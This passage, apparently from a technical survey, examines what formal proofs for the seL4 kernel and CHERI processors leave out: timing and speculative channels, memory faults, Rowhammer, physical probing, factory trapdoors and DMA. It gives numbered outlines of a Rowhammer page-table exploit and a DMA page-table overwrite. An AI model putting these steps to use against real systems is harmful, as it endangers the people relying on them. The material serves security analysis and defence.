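Another gap is concurrency. Slides from the BSDCan conference (2026) describe Morello as a four-core chip, but the monotonicity proof and *Morello-Cerise* both cover only sequential execution. If one core read a capability while another was replacing it in memory, and received the new tag with half of the old contents, it might end up with a valid capability that no instruction had created. Bauereiss and colleagues expect their result to carry over as long as a capability and its tag always appear to change together. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet proved it for Morello.

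The monotonicity proof also excludes parts of the chip that the instruction set does not define, such as the interrupt controller.

### How these results compare with seL4's

Monotonicity most closely resembles seL4's authority confinement theorem, since both limit the rights that hostile code can gain. If the policy is well-formed, seL4's limit holds for the whole run, including every kernel call and every switch between components. Morello's general theorem covers execution only until the next crossing into the kernel or another component, and must then be applied again. Researchers have proved a limit that holds across crossings for only one example.

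| | seL4 | Morello | CHERIoT-Ibex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | one kernel | every program on one instruction set | one processor design |
| Lowest level covered | machine code, in some configurations | instruction set | SystemVerilog design |
| Confidentiality theorem | yes, in some configurations | no | no |
| What checked the proof | Isabelle, with solvers for the machine code | Isabelle, with a solver for one lemma | a commercial verification tool, with a final argument on paper |

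seL4 has the stronger security theorems. Nothing proved about Morello corresponds to its confidentiality theorem. Morello's theorem is broader in another respect, because it applies to any program, including one that its developers never checked.

seL4's proofs assume that the processor carries out instructions as defined, and CHERIoT-Ibex's proof addresses that assumption. The two don't fit together directly, because seL4 relies on page tables and CHERIoT-Ibex has no virtual memory. CVA6-CHERI is a more promising match because it is a 64-bit RISC-V design, and seL4 already has isolation proofs for that architecture. Even if lowRISC finishes its proof of CVA6-CHERI, someone would still have to show that the instruction set definition used in it agrees with the hardware model behind seL4's proofs.

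## Timing channels that the proofs leave out

A confidentiality proof covers only what its model contains. If the real machine has an observable feature that the model lacks, a secret can leak through it without contradicting the theorem. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the method behind seL4's proofs has no concept of time, so it supports no claim about timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take.

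The omission starts with the instruction set, which defines the result of each instruction but not its duration. Designers leave duration undefined so that manufacturers can enlarge a cache or reorder instructions without breaking existing programs. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its hardware model omits some channels, so the confidentiality proof is valid but does not cover leaks through them.

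### Signalling through a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose the key store K and the network component N from the earlier example take turns on one processor. K's decryption code reads a table entry whose position depends on the key. This brings part of the table into the cache and may push out some of N's data. When N next uses that data, the access takes longer than usual. By timing only its own memory accesses, N learns something about which addresses K used, and so about the key.

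Researchers call this a side channel when K leaks by accident and a covert channel when hostile code inside K signals on purpose. A covert channel is the worst case, because the sender cooperates. An attacker who took over K could send the keys out through the cache, even though the theorem rules out every storage channel.

Side channels can also expose real keys. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) reproduced a known attack on the encryption program GnuPG. A spy program on another core used the shared cache to detect when GnuPG performed a certain arithmetic step, and the intervals between these steps encoded the secret key.

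### Speculative execution

Fast processors predict which way a program will branch, run ahead on that path, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Registers and memory then look as if the discarded instructions had never run, as the instruction set requires, but the cache still holds whatever those instructions loaded.

Two families of attack, both made public in 2018, exploit this. In Spectre, an attacker influences the processor's guesses so that a victim's code briefly runs in a way it otherwise never would, for instance past a check that should have stopped it. In Meltdown, the processor briefly lets later instructions use data from a forbidden read before it blocks the read. In both attacks, the discarded instructions leave a trace in the cache that depends on the secret, and the attacker reads that trace through a timing channel.

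Spectre makes it harder to rely on checking K's code for hostile behaviour. Buckley, Sison and colleagues note in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) that Spectre assembles a leaking program from pieces of innocent code, and they conclude that the operating system has to close timing channels itself.

### Time protection, step by step

Ge and colleagues built a defence against timing channels, called time protection, into an experimental version of seL4. It aims to keep seL4's scheduling domains from competing for the same hardware state. The kernel either gives each domain its own share of that state or resets the state before the next domain runs.

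1. **Divide the large caches.** A page of memory can occupy only certain places in a cache, and pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". The kernel gives N and K pages of different colours.
2. **Copy the kernel.** Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel's code and nearly all its data, because system calls leave traces in the cache too.
3. **Separate the interrupts.** While N runs, the kernel blocks interrupts from K's devices, which could otherwise shorten N's time slice and so send a signal.
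4. **Reset the rest.** At each switch, the kernel clears the small caches inside the core, the stored address translations and the branch predictor's history.
5. **Wait until a fixed time.** Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data in it. The kernel therefore delays the next domain until a set time after the timer interrupt, long enough for the slowest case.

The number of colours is

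$$\frac{S}{w \cdot P},$$

where $S$ is the size of the cache, $w$ is the number of alternative places it has for each piece of data, and $P$ is the page size. The Arm board in the experiments had a 1 MiB second-level (L2) cache with $w = 16$. With pages of 4 KiB, that gives 16 colours. The Intel processor's first-level (L1) data cache had 32 KiB and $w = 8$, which gives one colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to reset it.

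This scheme assumes that different domains do not run at the same time. Two domains on different cores could signal to each other by varying how heavily they use the shared path to memory, and dividing or resetting caches does not prevent this. To stop covert channels, all cores must therefore run the same domain at any one time.

### Measured leaks and costs

Ge and colleagues measured how much a receiver could learn, on average, from each symbol a sender transmitted on an Intel Core i7-4700 and an Arm Cortex-A9. The table gives their results in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random variation produces a small apparent leak even where none exists, so a result counts as evidence of a leak only if it exceeds the number in brackets.

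| What carries the signal | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Stored address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
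| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
| Duration of the reset | 8.4 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1,400 | 16.3 (24.6) |

A separate test showed why each domain needs its own kernel. When only user memory was divided between domains on the Intel machine, a sender could transmit 395 bits per second by choosing which system calls to make. Separate kernels cut the channel's capacity from 790 to 0.6 millibits per symbol.

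The clear failure is the Intel L2 cache, which leaked about 50 millibits per symbol. Ge and colleagues blame the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data it expects a program to need soon, because switching it off cut the leak to 6.4 millibits. At one symbol every 2 milliseconds, the rate in the system-call test, a 50-millibit leak would amount to about 25 bits per second, enough in principle to transmit a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Some of the Arm tests were also noisy enough to hide a smaller leak, and no measurement can show that a channel is completely absent.

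The protection added little overhead. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds instead of less than 2, and padding extended this to roughly 60. With time slices of 10 milliseconds, a padded switch uses about 0.6% of the processor's time. In tests of full protection, benchmark programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because a competing program could no longer push their data out of the cache. Sending a message between programs took 13–15% longer on Arm and about the same time on Intel.

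### Missing reset operations

The Intel machine had an instruction to clear every cache, but not one for the L1 caches alone. Clearing everything could take half a millisecond, including the time to reload data. The kernel instead filled the L1 caches with its own data and code, a method that depends on undocumented details of the chip.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the x86 processor and both Arm platforms in the group's tests could not reset many parts of the core's state, and that some of these parts could not be switched off. None of the platforms had a hardware operation for waiting until a fixed time. Those tests are several years old, but Sison still describes modern hardware as largely lacking at least some of the necessary features.

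RISC-V is open to extension, so researchers could add what was missing. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction called fence.t, which makes the timing of later instructions independent of what ran before. In that version, the kernel chose which parts of the core to clear. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) compared three implementations of fence.t on CVA6, an open-source core. Clearing all state that the instruction set does not define worked best, with a slowdown of about 2% and negligible extra hardware.

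CVA6 runs instructions in order, and faster processors have much more hidden state to clear. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to the OpenC910, which runs instructions out of order. They report that it fully protects that core and reduces performance by 1.0%.

Cheshire, a research platform built around CVA6, now combines fence.t and built-in padding with a large cache. The kernel can divide this cache into partitions of different sizes and clear each one separately.

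### How far the proof has come

Predicting exact execution times would require a complete model of the processor, including rules for replacing cached data that manufacturers rarely publish. Buckley and colleagues avoid this by asking which addresses the kernel might touch, without asking in what order. While a domain $d$ is running, the condition is

$$touched \subseteq partition(d).$$

If this holds, accesses in any order affect only $d$'s own share of the large caches and the state inside the core, which the next switch resets. The team proved in Isabelle that a kernel has time protection if it meets this condition, has a suitable confidentiality proof and carries out the switch correctly. The theorem also assumes that the hardware's reset operations work, that each has a known worst-case time, and that the kernel can divide the caches. It covers a single core and domains that do not communicate.

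The formal work has already exposed a flaw in how the original design handled the small amount of kernel data that all domains share. The kernel loaded this data into the cache at every switch to put the cache into a known state, but Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads cannot guarantee that state without knowledge of the cache's replacement rules. They now believe the kernel can reduce the shared data to a few items that it always reads in the same order.

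They also measured the system-call channel on CVA6 with fence.t. Separate kernels reduced it from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, the level of the noise.

The remaining step is to prove that seL4 itself meets the theorem's conditions. The team first planned to have the specification record each address as the kernel accessed it. But many existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing, and under this plan each read changed the record. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 broken proofs, in addition to those the team had already repaired.

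The new plan fixes each domain's permitted addresses in advance. The team aims to prove, as an invariant, that references between kernel objects never lead outside this set. Nair began to develop this approach in a 2025 thesis. Refinement should then carry the invariant down to the C code and show that every memory access there stays within the set. Reads no longer change anything in the specification, which removes the main cause of the broken proofs. In September 2026, the invariant proof and the work on the C code were still in progress.

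### Messages that go only one way

N and K need to communicate, so a theorem about completely isolated domains is not enough. Their mailbox complies with seL4's confidentiality policy, but it has a timing channel in the wrong direction, from K to N. When K reads a message, it changes which parts of the mailbox are in the cache. N can later time its own access to the mailbox and learn which parts K read. Hostile code in K could use this to leak the keys to N.

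Notifications have a similar problem. To deliver one, the kernel must write to K's data, and the time this takes depends on what K has been doing. Making every delivery take the same time would not be enough, because the kernel's accesses also leave traces in the L1 caches.

Sison describes three solutions for shared memory that a colleague, Varun Sethu, tested on seL4:

- The kernel can copy each message between separate buffers during the switch. This closed the channel, but with an overhead of roughly 19–34% per page.
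- It can reserve some cache colours for shared memory. This wastes space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours, and the kernel still has to reset the reserved part.
- It can load the shared buffer into the cache at every switch, in place of a true reset. This still leaked when the buffer was too large for its part of the cache.

The team has since moved to Cheshire, where the kernel can clear only the partition that holds the shared memory. In September 2026 the developers were adding the padding this operation needs. They have not yet proved that the new mechanisms are free of timing channels.

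### Speculation on CHERI processors

CHERI's guarantees apply to the instruction set, and a speculating processor can break them temporarily. *SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers attacked CHERI-Toooba, a speculative CHERI processor, and bypassed its memory protection. Those researchers proposed a rule for chip designers, the Capability Speculation Contract, which says that even during speculation, a processor may access memory only with capabilities that the program already has in its registers or can reach from them through memory. These capabilities resemble the reachable set in Morello's monotonicity theorem.

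On a processor that follows the contract, a browser's JavaScript engine with no capability to the encryption keys cannot read them, even briefly. The network code does have that capability, and the contract doesn't stop it from leaking the keys. Cryptographers usually prevent such leaks by writing "constant-time" code, in which neither the choice of branch nor any memory address depends on a secret. Speculation can defeat this protection by sending the processor into other code that uses the secret as an address.

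BLACKOUT, an extension of CHERI, addresses timing channels by marking capabilities to secret data. The hardware tracks every value derived from that data and prevents it from being used as an address or to choose a branch. But programs keep secret and public values together on the stack, and the unmarked stack capability covers both. Compiled code avoids using that capability to access secrets, but the processor may still do so during speculation. Song and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on the BLACKOUT prototype.

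Their own design, SCHERI, treats data on the stack as secret unless it is marked as public. They proved that programs that are constant-time without speculation remain constant-time when the processor speculates. The proof applies to a formal model of a processor, and only to programs already free of ordinary timing leaks.

Time protection would be hard to combine with CHERI's small compartments. A reset and padding of 60 microseconds takes up only 0.6% of the time if it happens every 10 milliseconds, but a browser that crossed between compartments 10,000 times a second would spend more than half its time on resets and padding. Faster reset operations would help, but designers will probably have to group compartments into larger domains and accept some leakage within each.

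### Altering data and leaking secrets

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann based their case for perfect digital boundaries on the fact that a remote attacker can only send bits. Timing channels don't weaken that argument for attacks that alter data. On hardware that meets the proofs' assumptions, N can change K's keys only by making the processor write to memory. The instruction set defines every way to do that, so a proof can cover them all, and measuring time doesn't add another. The seL4 Foundation accordingly applies its assumption about hidden channels only to confidentiality, not to integrity or functional correctness. Rowhammer does threaten integrity, because it changes memory that the program never writes to, but it works by disturbing the memory chip, not through a timing channel.

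The argument is much weaker for secrets. To learn a secret, N needs only to observe something that varies with it, and no instruction set lists everything that does. Researchers have found such signals in caches, branch predictors, interrupts and even the operation meant to erase the other signals. A finished proof of time protection would exclude every channel through the hardware state in its model, but chip designers would still have to ensure that the model leaves nothing out.

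A small leak can also do lasting damage, because keys are short and a leaked key cannot be made secret again. If K's key authorises commands, an attacker who learns it can send commands that pass every integrity check. The barrier between a car's entertainment system and its brakes mainly has to prevent interference, so timing leaks matter little there unless the brakes accept commands authorised by a secret key. A banking app on a phone has to keep secrets from other apps on the same processor, and today's proofs are incomplete for that purpose.

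## Physical faults, tampering and dishonest manufacture

All the guarantees in the previous sections depend on a physical machine. For seL4, the seL4 Foundation assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. CHERI's proofs need the same assumption. It can fail without any attacker. It can also fail because of someone who runs a program on the machine, handles it, or alters its chips in the factory. (Design errors like those in CHERIoT-Ibex are a different problem, because a proof about the design can expose them.)

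### Random faults in memory

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The bit can change because a particle from space strikes the cell, or because the cell or its wiring is weak. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports fault rates of 72.08 and 96.44 FIT per memory chip for server memory from two manufacturers. One FIT is one failure per billion hours. These rates count physical causes, and a single fault can produce many wrong bits.

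Consider a server with eight memory modules of 18 chips each, or 144 chips. At the lower rate, the expected number of faults per year is

$$144 \times 8{,}760 \times \frac{72.08}{10^9} \approx 0.09,$$

or one fault about every 11 years. At the higher rate, it is one every 8 years. A fleet of 100,000 such servers would have 25 to 33 faults a day.

These rates imply that 1.1–1.5% of modules develop a fault each year, but other machines may be less reliable. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a field study from 2009, found errors in more than 8% of modules a year. Ordinary computers show the problem too. In one week, Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports from its software, and its tools flagged roughly 25,000 as possible bit flips.

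Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits calculated from the data, which the memory controller uses to find and repair errors. The common SEC-DED scheme repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two. The stronger Chipkill scheme can repair everything that a single faulty chip gets wrong. Beigi and colleagues estimated how often a fault in one chip would defeat each scheme, which gives these figures for the example:

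| | One server | 100,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults of any kind | one in 8–11 years | 25–33 a day |
| Faults that SEC-DED cannot fully correct | one in 35–46 years | 6–8 a day |
| Faults that Chipkill cannot fully correct | none | none |

The zeros cover only faults in a single chip, so faults in two chips at once could still defeat Chipkill. This is rare in practice. In just over two years, the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer in Barcelona, which had more than 25,000 modules with Chipkill, logged 4.5 million corrected errors and 71 uncorrected ones. An error that the machine detects but can't correct is less dangerous than an unnoticed one, because the machine can stop instead of continuing with wrong data.

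Cosmic rays, the seL4 Foundation's example, may not be the main cause of DRAM errors. In *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024), Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues compared errors on the MareNostrum supercomputer with neutron counts and found no sign of a connection, though they recommend repeating the study at higher altitudes. In the data from Beigi and colleagues, only 28–39% of faults looked like one-off events.

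Most random faults also miss the kernel. Suppose the kernel's code, its capabilities and all the page tables take up 1% of memory. Without error correction, about 70 to 90 single-bit faults a year would hit that 1% across the fleet of 100,000 servers. Many would do nothing or cause a crash, and an attacker could not choose which bit changed. Random memory faults are therefore mainly a reliability problem, and good error correction makes them rare.

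### Processors that calculate wrongly

Memory correction doesn't help if the processor makes the mistake, because the wrong result is stored with a valid correction code. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies chips in Google's data centres and estimates that factory tests miss about 5,000 defective chips per million, when the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

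If each server in the example fleet has two processors, about 200 processors would have this defect. In one set of tests, the median defective chip gave a wrong result about once every 50 days of checked running time. If the defect affected the circuit that compares numbers, a capability check could succeed when it should fail.

Researchers disagree about how much ageing contributes. Mitra and colleagues saw many chips pass their tests when new and fail later, but usually much earlier than normal wear would explain. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective graphics processors at ByteDance, attributes many such faults to ageing. It also reports that standard tests missed over 60% of defective devices, so an operator cannot rule out such defects by testing each chip once.

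### Rowhammer and the kernel

Rowhammer works because each access to a row of DRAM cells slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a row is accessed enough times before the memory refreshes its charge, bits in the neighbouring rows flip. According to *RowHammer* (2019), the flips occur at consistently predictable positions, so an attacker can aim them.

Researchers discovered the effect in 2014 and used it the following year to gain kernel privileges. A typical attack on page tables works like this:

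1. The program hammers its own memory and records which bits flip.
2. It gives up a page with a suitable weak bit and gets the kernel to reuse that page for one of the program's page tables.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows again. The flip changes the physical address in a page-table entry, so that the entry now points to another of the program's page tables.
4. The program can now edit that page table and give itself access to any memory.

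*ρHammer* (2025) gained read and write access to page tables on two platforms, taking about three minutes on average on one and 51 seconds on the other.

Those attacks were on Linux, but seL4 keeps its page tables in the same kind of memory. seL4's proof shows that no kernel call by the network component N can make one of N's page tables point to the key store K's memory. Rowhammer makes the change without a kernel call, so the proof does not exclude it. Step 2 might be easier for an seL4 program with spare untyped memory, because the program has a lot of control over which page becomes a page table. A designer can remove this advantage by giving untrusted components no untyped memory, but a neighbouring row might still contain K's data or the kernel's.

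Memory makers added circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but researchers found access patterns that get around them. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) cites a 2022 study in which every recent DDR4 chip tested was vulnerable. The Phoenix attack, listed in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), shows that the problem persists in the newer DDR5 memory.

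Error correction (ECC) makes attacks harder, because the attacker must flip several bits in one word, but it doesn't rule them out. Researchers attacked DDR4 servers with ECC in 2025, and *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on graphics processors with ECC.

Software can also keep different components' memory far enough apart that hammering one component's memory does not disturb another's. This should suit seL4, because the system's designer decides which memory each component gets. But the designer needs to know how addresses map to physical rows and how far the disturbance reaches, and the kernel's proof covers neither.

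Rowhammer also weakens the argument that an attacker across a network can only send bits. In *Nethammer* (2018), researchers caused bit flips by sending network requests, without running any program on the target. Some flips stopped the machine at once, and others damaged the stored kernel so that it no longer booted. The attackers had little control over which bits changed, so this is better evidence of a threat to availability than of a way to steal keys. Still, ordinary messages can be enough to break an assumption of the proof.

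### Bit flips in CHERI capabilities

A CHERI capability in main memory is also stored as electric charge. Any ordinary write to it clears its tag, but a bit flip in its bounds does not, so the altered capability stays valid. In simplified terms, a single flip could move the top of the earlier 64-byte buffer from 0x12040 to 0x12440, giving the program access to another 1,024 bytes. Large CHERI systems usually keep the tags in DRAM too. Programs cannot address the tags, but Rowhammer could still flip them if a program can access a row close enough to them.

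Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, tested what such faults would allow on an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor. One fault was enough to overflow a buffer, change data that controlled a decision, or keep using freed memory. To keep using freed memory, the fault had to be in the table that the revocation sweep uses to find memory the program has freed. Taking over the program's control flow took one or two faults. The second was needed when the attacker wrote a false return address as ordinary data, because that write cleared the address's tag and the fault had to set it again.

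These numbers are lower limits because the emulator placed each fault at exactly the right bit and moment. Schreyer did not try the attacks on Morello. CHERI still makes the software bugs harder to exploit, because without it an attacker could exploit them without causing a fault. Its designers explicitly state that it is not meant to prevent physical attacks.

She recommends error correction for the tags and a cryptographic code over the other fields of each capability. The processor would check this code before using the capability. She also suggests using compartments to limit the damage from a successful attack.

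### An attacker who can touch the machine

An attacker with physical access to the device can cause faults more directly. A brief drop in the supply voltage, an irregular clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser can make a processor skip part of its work. Schreyer modelled a fault that makes the processor skip the capability check on a write but still perform the write. CHERI does both in a single instruction, so repeating the instruction afterwards doesn't help, because the unchecked write has already happened. A program would need a separate check before the write, and the attacker would then have to cause two well-timed faults instead of one.

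Manufacturers can add voltage and clock monitors, and cases that show if they have been opened. Laser attacks require removing the chip's packaging, and protective coatings make this harder. These measures matter most for cars, sensors and other devices that an attacker can buy or steal and study at leisure.

An attacker can also probe the wires between chips. This threatens confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts its memory so that a customer's data stays secret even from the company operating the server. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, broke this protection with a small device between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, put the cost of that attack's device at less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent under $1,000 on the equipment for *TEE.fail*, whereas earlier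 work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

All three attacks exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value:

$$c = E_k(address, data).$$

An attacker who watches the wires can therefore recognise repeated values and work out what some of them stand for, without breaking the cipher. Battering RAM also redirects memory accesses, so that two addresses lead to the same memory location. Chuang and colleagues used their method to extract the secret key that an Intel processor uses to certify what software it is running. Anyone with that key can forge a certificate, so a certificate would no longer be evidence to a customer that a distant server was running seL4.

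Intel and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), replied that their products do not promise to stop such physical attacks. AMD planned no countermeasure. Intel pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against redirected accesses, but Chuang and colleagues report that an update cannot fix the encryption in existing chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to withstand. His objection is reasonable where customers use the technology because they do not trust the server's operator, as some blockchain services do.

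For now, the main defence is to know where the machine is. Some services have begun to check that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only particular processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since the attacker has to install a device on the machine. But the customer then has to trust the guards and maintenance staff, which encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

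seL4 and CHERI do not encrypt memory themselves. Without encryption in the hardware, K's keys pass along the memory wires in readable form, and someone who can change the signals can alter page tables or capabilities as well.

### Changes made in the factory

A dishonest manufacturer can build a weakness into the chip. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated this by hiding a circuit called A2 in a processor they had manufactured. A2 contains a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. Normal programs switch the wire so rarely that the charge leaks away. An attacker's program repeats an unusual sequence of instructions until the capacitor is full. The circuit then sets the bit that puts the processor in its privileged mode.

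Another team had shown in 2013 that a chip can be sabotaged without adding a circuit. They changed the chemical treatment of existing transistors in a design for a random-number generator so that an attacker could guess the keys made from its output. The wiring stayed the same, and the generator still passed its built-in tests.

A proof about the design cannot reveal either change. The proof for CHERIoT-Ibex, for example, is about its SystemVerilog source. Engineers and their tools turn that source into a network of gates and then a physical layout, which the factory makes into silicon. If the factory adds A2, the theorem is still true of the source, but the customer has a different processor. The model does not include the charge on A2's capacitor. seL4's isolation theorems also fail on such a chip, because a user program can enter kernel mode without going through the kernel.

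In *Gaming the Future*, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that most research on hardware security addresses only risks that arise after manufacture. They count CHERI as part of this research, along with security chips, tamper-detecting cases and secure start-up procedures. They are right that none of these would stop a factory from adding a trapdoor.

The three authors think it likely that the US government has secretly ordered chipmakers to install trapdoors. They infer this from its use of secret orders to obtain customers' data from software companies. That practice shows that the government has a motive and a legal tool, but not that it has altered any chips. In 2014, an IBM executive promised publicly that his company would not comply with such orders. The authors reply that such promises are hard to rely on because the penalties for disobeying or disclosing an order are heavy. Buyers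 cannot check whether a manufacturer has kept its promise, so the problem exists even if every current manufacturer is honest.

### Remedies for dishonest manufacture

**Inspection.** Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trapdoor that waits for a secret signal. If the signal is a particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Inspectors can instead photograph the layers of a chip with an electron microscope and compare them with the design. In a 2023 trial on four chips, one team made 40 small changes to the design files so they no longer matched the chips, and another team found 37 of the changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and the most advanced processors have much smaller features.

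This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so it works only on samples. If a factory alters 1% of its chips at random, inspectors need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one, even if they never overlook a change. If the factory alters only the ten chips it sends to one customer, that customer will learn almost nothing from samples of the general supply.

Miller and his co-authors suggest using reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) to guard against sabotage by the factory. The factory makes an array of general-purpose blocks, and the buyer later decides which circuit each block will form. If the buyer chooses the layout at random, the factory does not know where the privilege bit will be. If it sabotages one block out of 100,000, and ten blocks are critical to security, the chance that it has hit a critical one is 1 in 10,000. Each machine can also have its own layout, so a trapdoor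 that works on one will probably not work on another.

A factory can still sabotage the fixed parts of the chip, such as the circuit that loads the layout, or alter many blocks at once. The buyer must also trust the computer that generates the layout. FPGAs are slower and larger than ordinary chips that do a similar job, but a small processor fits on one easily. The Sonata board already runs CHERIoT on an FPGA, though without random placement.

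**Diverse redundant hardware.** Three processors from different manufacturers can do the same calculation, and a circuit can compare their results and accept the majority answer. If each processor independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.03%. Independence is a strong assumption, because competing companies may use the same factory or design tools. The comparison circuit must not be compromised either, but it can be simple enough to inspect or to build from basic parts.

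Comparing the outputs of several processors also catches random errors, which is why operators of safety-critical systems use duplicate and triple hardware. Mitra and colleagues think this uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres. Voting also does not protect secrets, because every processor holds the key and one compromised chip can leak it while giving correct answers.

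Miller and his co-authors also name public blockchains and proofs of correct execution as ways to check results. In a blockchain, many independently owned machines repeat each calculation, which is diverse redundancy on a very large scale. With a proof of correct execution, one machine does the calculation and produces mathematical evidence that others can check with much less computation. A dishonest processor can then withhold a result but cannot get a false one accepted, provided the checkers are honest. The machine doing the calculation still has access to the data and could leak it.

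According to the paper, all these techniques cost far more than simply building a correct machine, and buyers are likely to pay for them only in a few uses, such as cryptocurrency. A control computer for a dam or power station might also justify the expense, because its critical calculations are often small and wrong commands matter more than leaked data.

### What can be tested and what must be accepted

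The seL4 Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must check these by means other than proof. Testing works best for random faults, because they do not adapt to the tests. An operator can measure error rates, choose stronger error correction and replace failing parts, although silent processor defects are hard to find. Rowhammer tests are less conclusive because they can show that a memory module is vulnerable, but a module that withstands every known access pattern may still fail under a new one.

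Engineers can make physical attacks more expensive with glitch detectors, encrypted memory and locked rooms, but they cannot rule them out. The 2025 attacks show that published estimates of an attack's cost can be far too high. Inspection, random placement and diverse suppliers make it harder and riskier for a factory to tamper with chips, but not impossible. The expense of physical attacks still protects against mass attacks, because an attacker who must open each machine pays again for every one. An altered chip design removes that protection, because the factory pays for the change once and then copies it into every chip.

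The owner of a system has to trust both some of its hardware, even if only the parts that inspect or compare the rest, and the people with access to that trusted hardware. A small trusted part, such as a circuit that compares three answers, can be enough to protect integrity, but protecting confidentiality requires trusting every chip that handles the secret in readable form.

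## Whole systems built on seL4, and what attacks and audits found

Even on sound hardware, seL4 runs alongside software that nobody has proved correct. The kernel enforces whatever distribution of capabilities the designer chose, and other code handles network cards, screens and files. A mistake in that code can be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the kernel.

### Components that have to be trusted

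Many systems need a trusted component with access to both sides of a boundary, like the router manager described earlier. Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, describes another example in the programme for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit. His display system lets someone who works on a sensitive network also use the internet from the same terminal. A small broker is the only component with access to both networks. seL4 keeps everything else apart, so reviewers can concentrate on the broker. But if an attacker takes over the broker, the kernel will let them use both networks, because the broker has capabilities for both.

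Systems that change while running tend to need more trusted code. In a static system, the verified initialiser hands out all the capabilities once, and ordinary components receive no untyped memory. A cloud server has to start and stop its customers' programs, so it needs a trusted component that can create and delete kernel objects. Researchers at UNSW Sydney, where the Trustworthy Systems group is based, are testing such a design in a prototype called Carrels, whose containers can start, stop and move between machines.

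### Device drivers and DMA

Page tables confine a driver's own code, but direct memory access (DMA) gives the driver a way around them. Suppose the network component N controls a network card that stores incoming packets in memory by itself:

1. N tells the card the physical address at which to put the next packet.
2. N gives the address of one of the key store K's page tables instead of its own buffer.
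3. A packet arrives, and the card writes its contents over the page table.

N's own code never writes to K's memory, and the card's write bypasses the kernel. An attacker who controls both N and the packet can therefore choose the new contents of the page table.

An IOMMU, a circuit between the devices and memory, prevents this by letting each device reach only the addresses listed in a table, much as page tables restrict programs. If the card's table lists only N's buffers, the write in step 3 fails. Without an IOMMU, the designer has to trust every driver that controls a DMA device or avoid using DMA.

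Software support for IOMMUs on seL4 is recent. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit Release 2.3.0*, x86 systems built with the Microkit framework had the IOMMU switched off until that release in July 2026. Until then, drivers for DMA devices on those systems were part of the trusted computing base. The Trustworthy Systems group is still working on a clean model for IOMMU support.

### Starting the machine

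seL4's unproved boot code makes more decisions than the rest of the kernel, such as which memory exists and which capabilities to create first. If it listed the same memory twice, two components could each receive a valid capability to it.

The code also has to work on different kinds of machine. On Arm, it uses a memory map fixed when the kernel is compiled, but Arm servers provide one only when they start. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a Swiss company building a cloud platform on seL4, proposes moving these decisions into a separate program that runs first and passes the kernel a list of resources. That program would still have to be correct, but a clear statement of the kernel's start-up requirements would make the remaining boot code easier to specify.

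### Old software in virtual machines

Few organisations can rewrite all their software for seL4, so they run much of it in virtual machines. The existing operating system, called the guest, runs directly on the processor but can access only the memory the designer assigned to it. If it tries to use a device it can't access directly, the processor hands control to seL4, which sends a message to a virtual machine monitor. The monitor is a user program that imitates the device and lets the guest continue.

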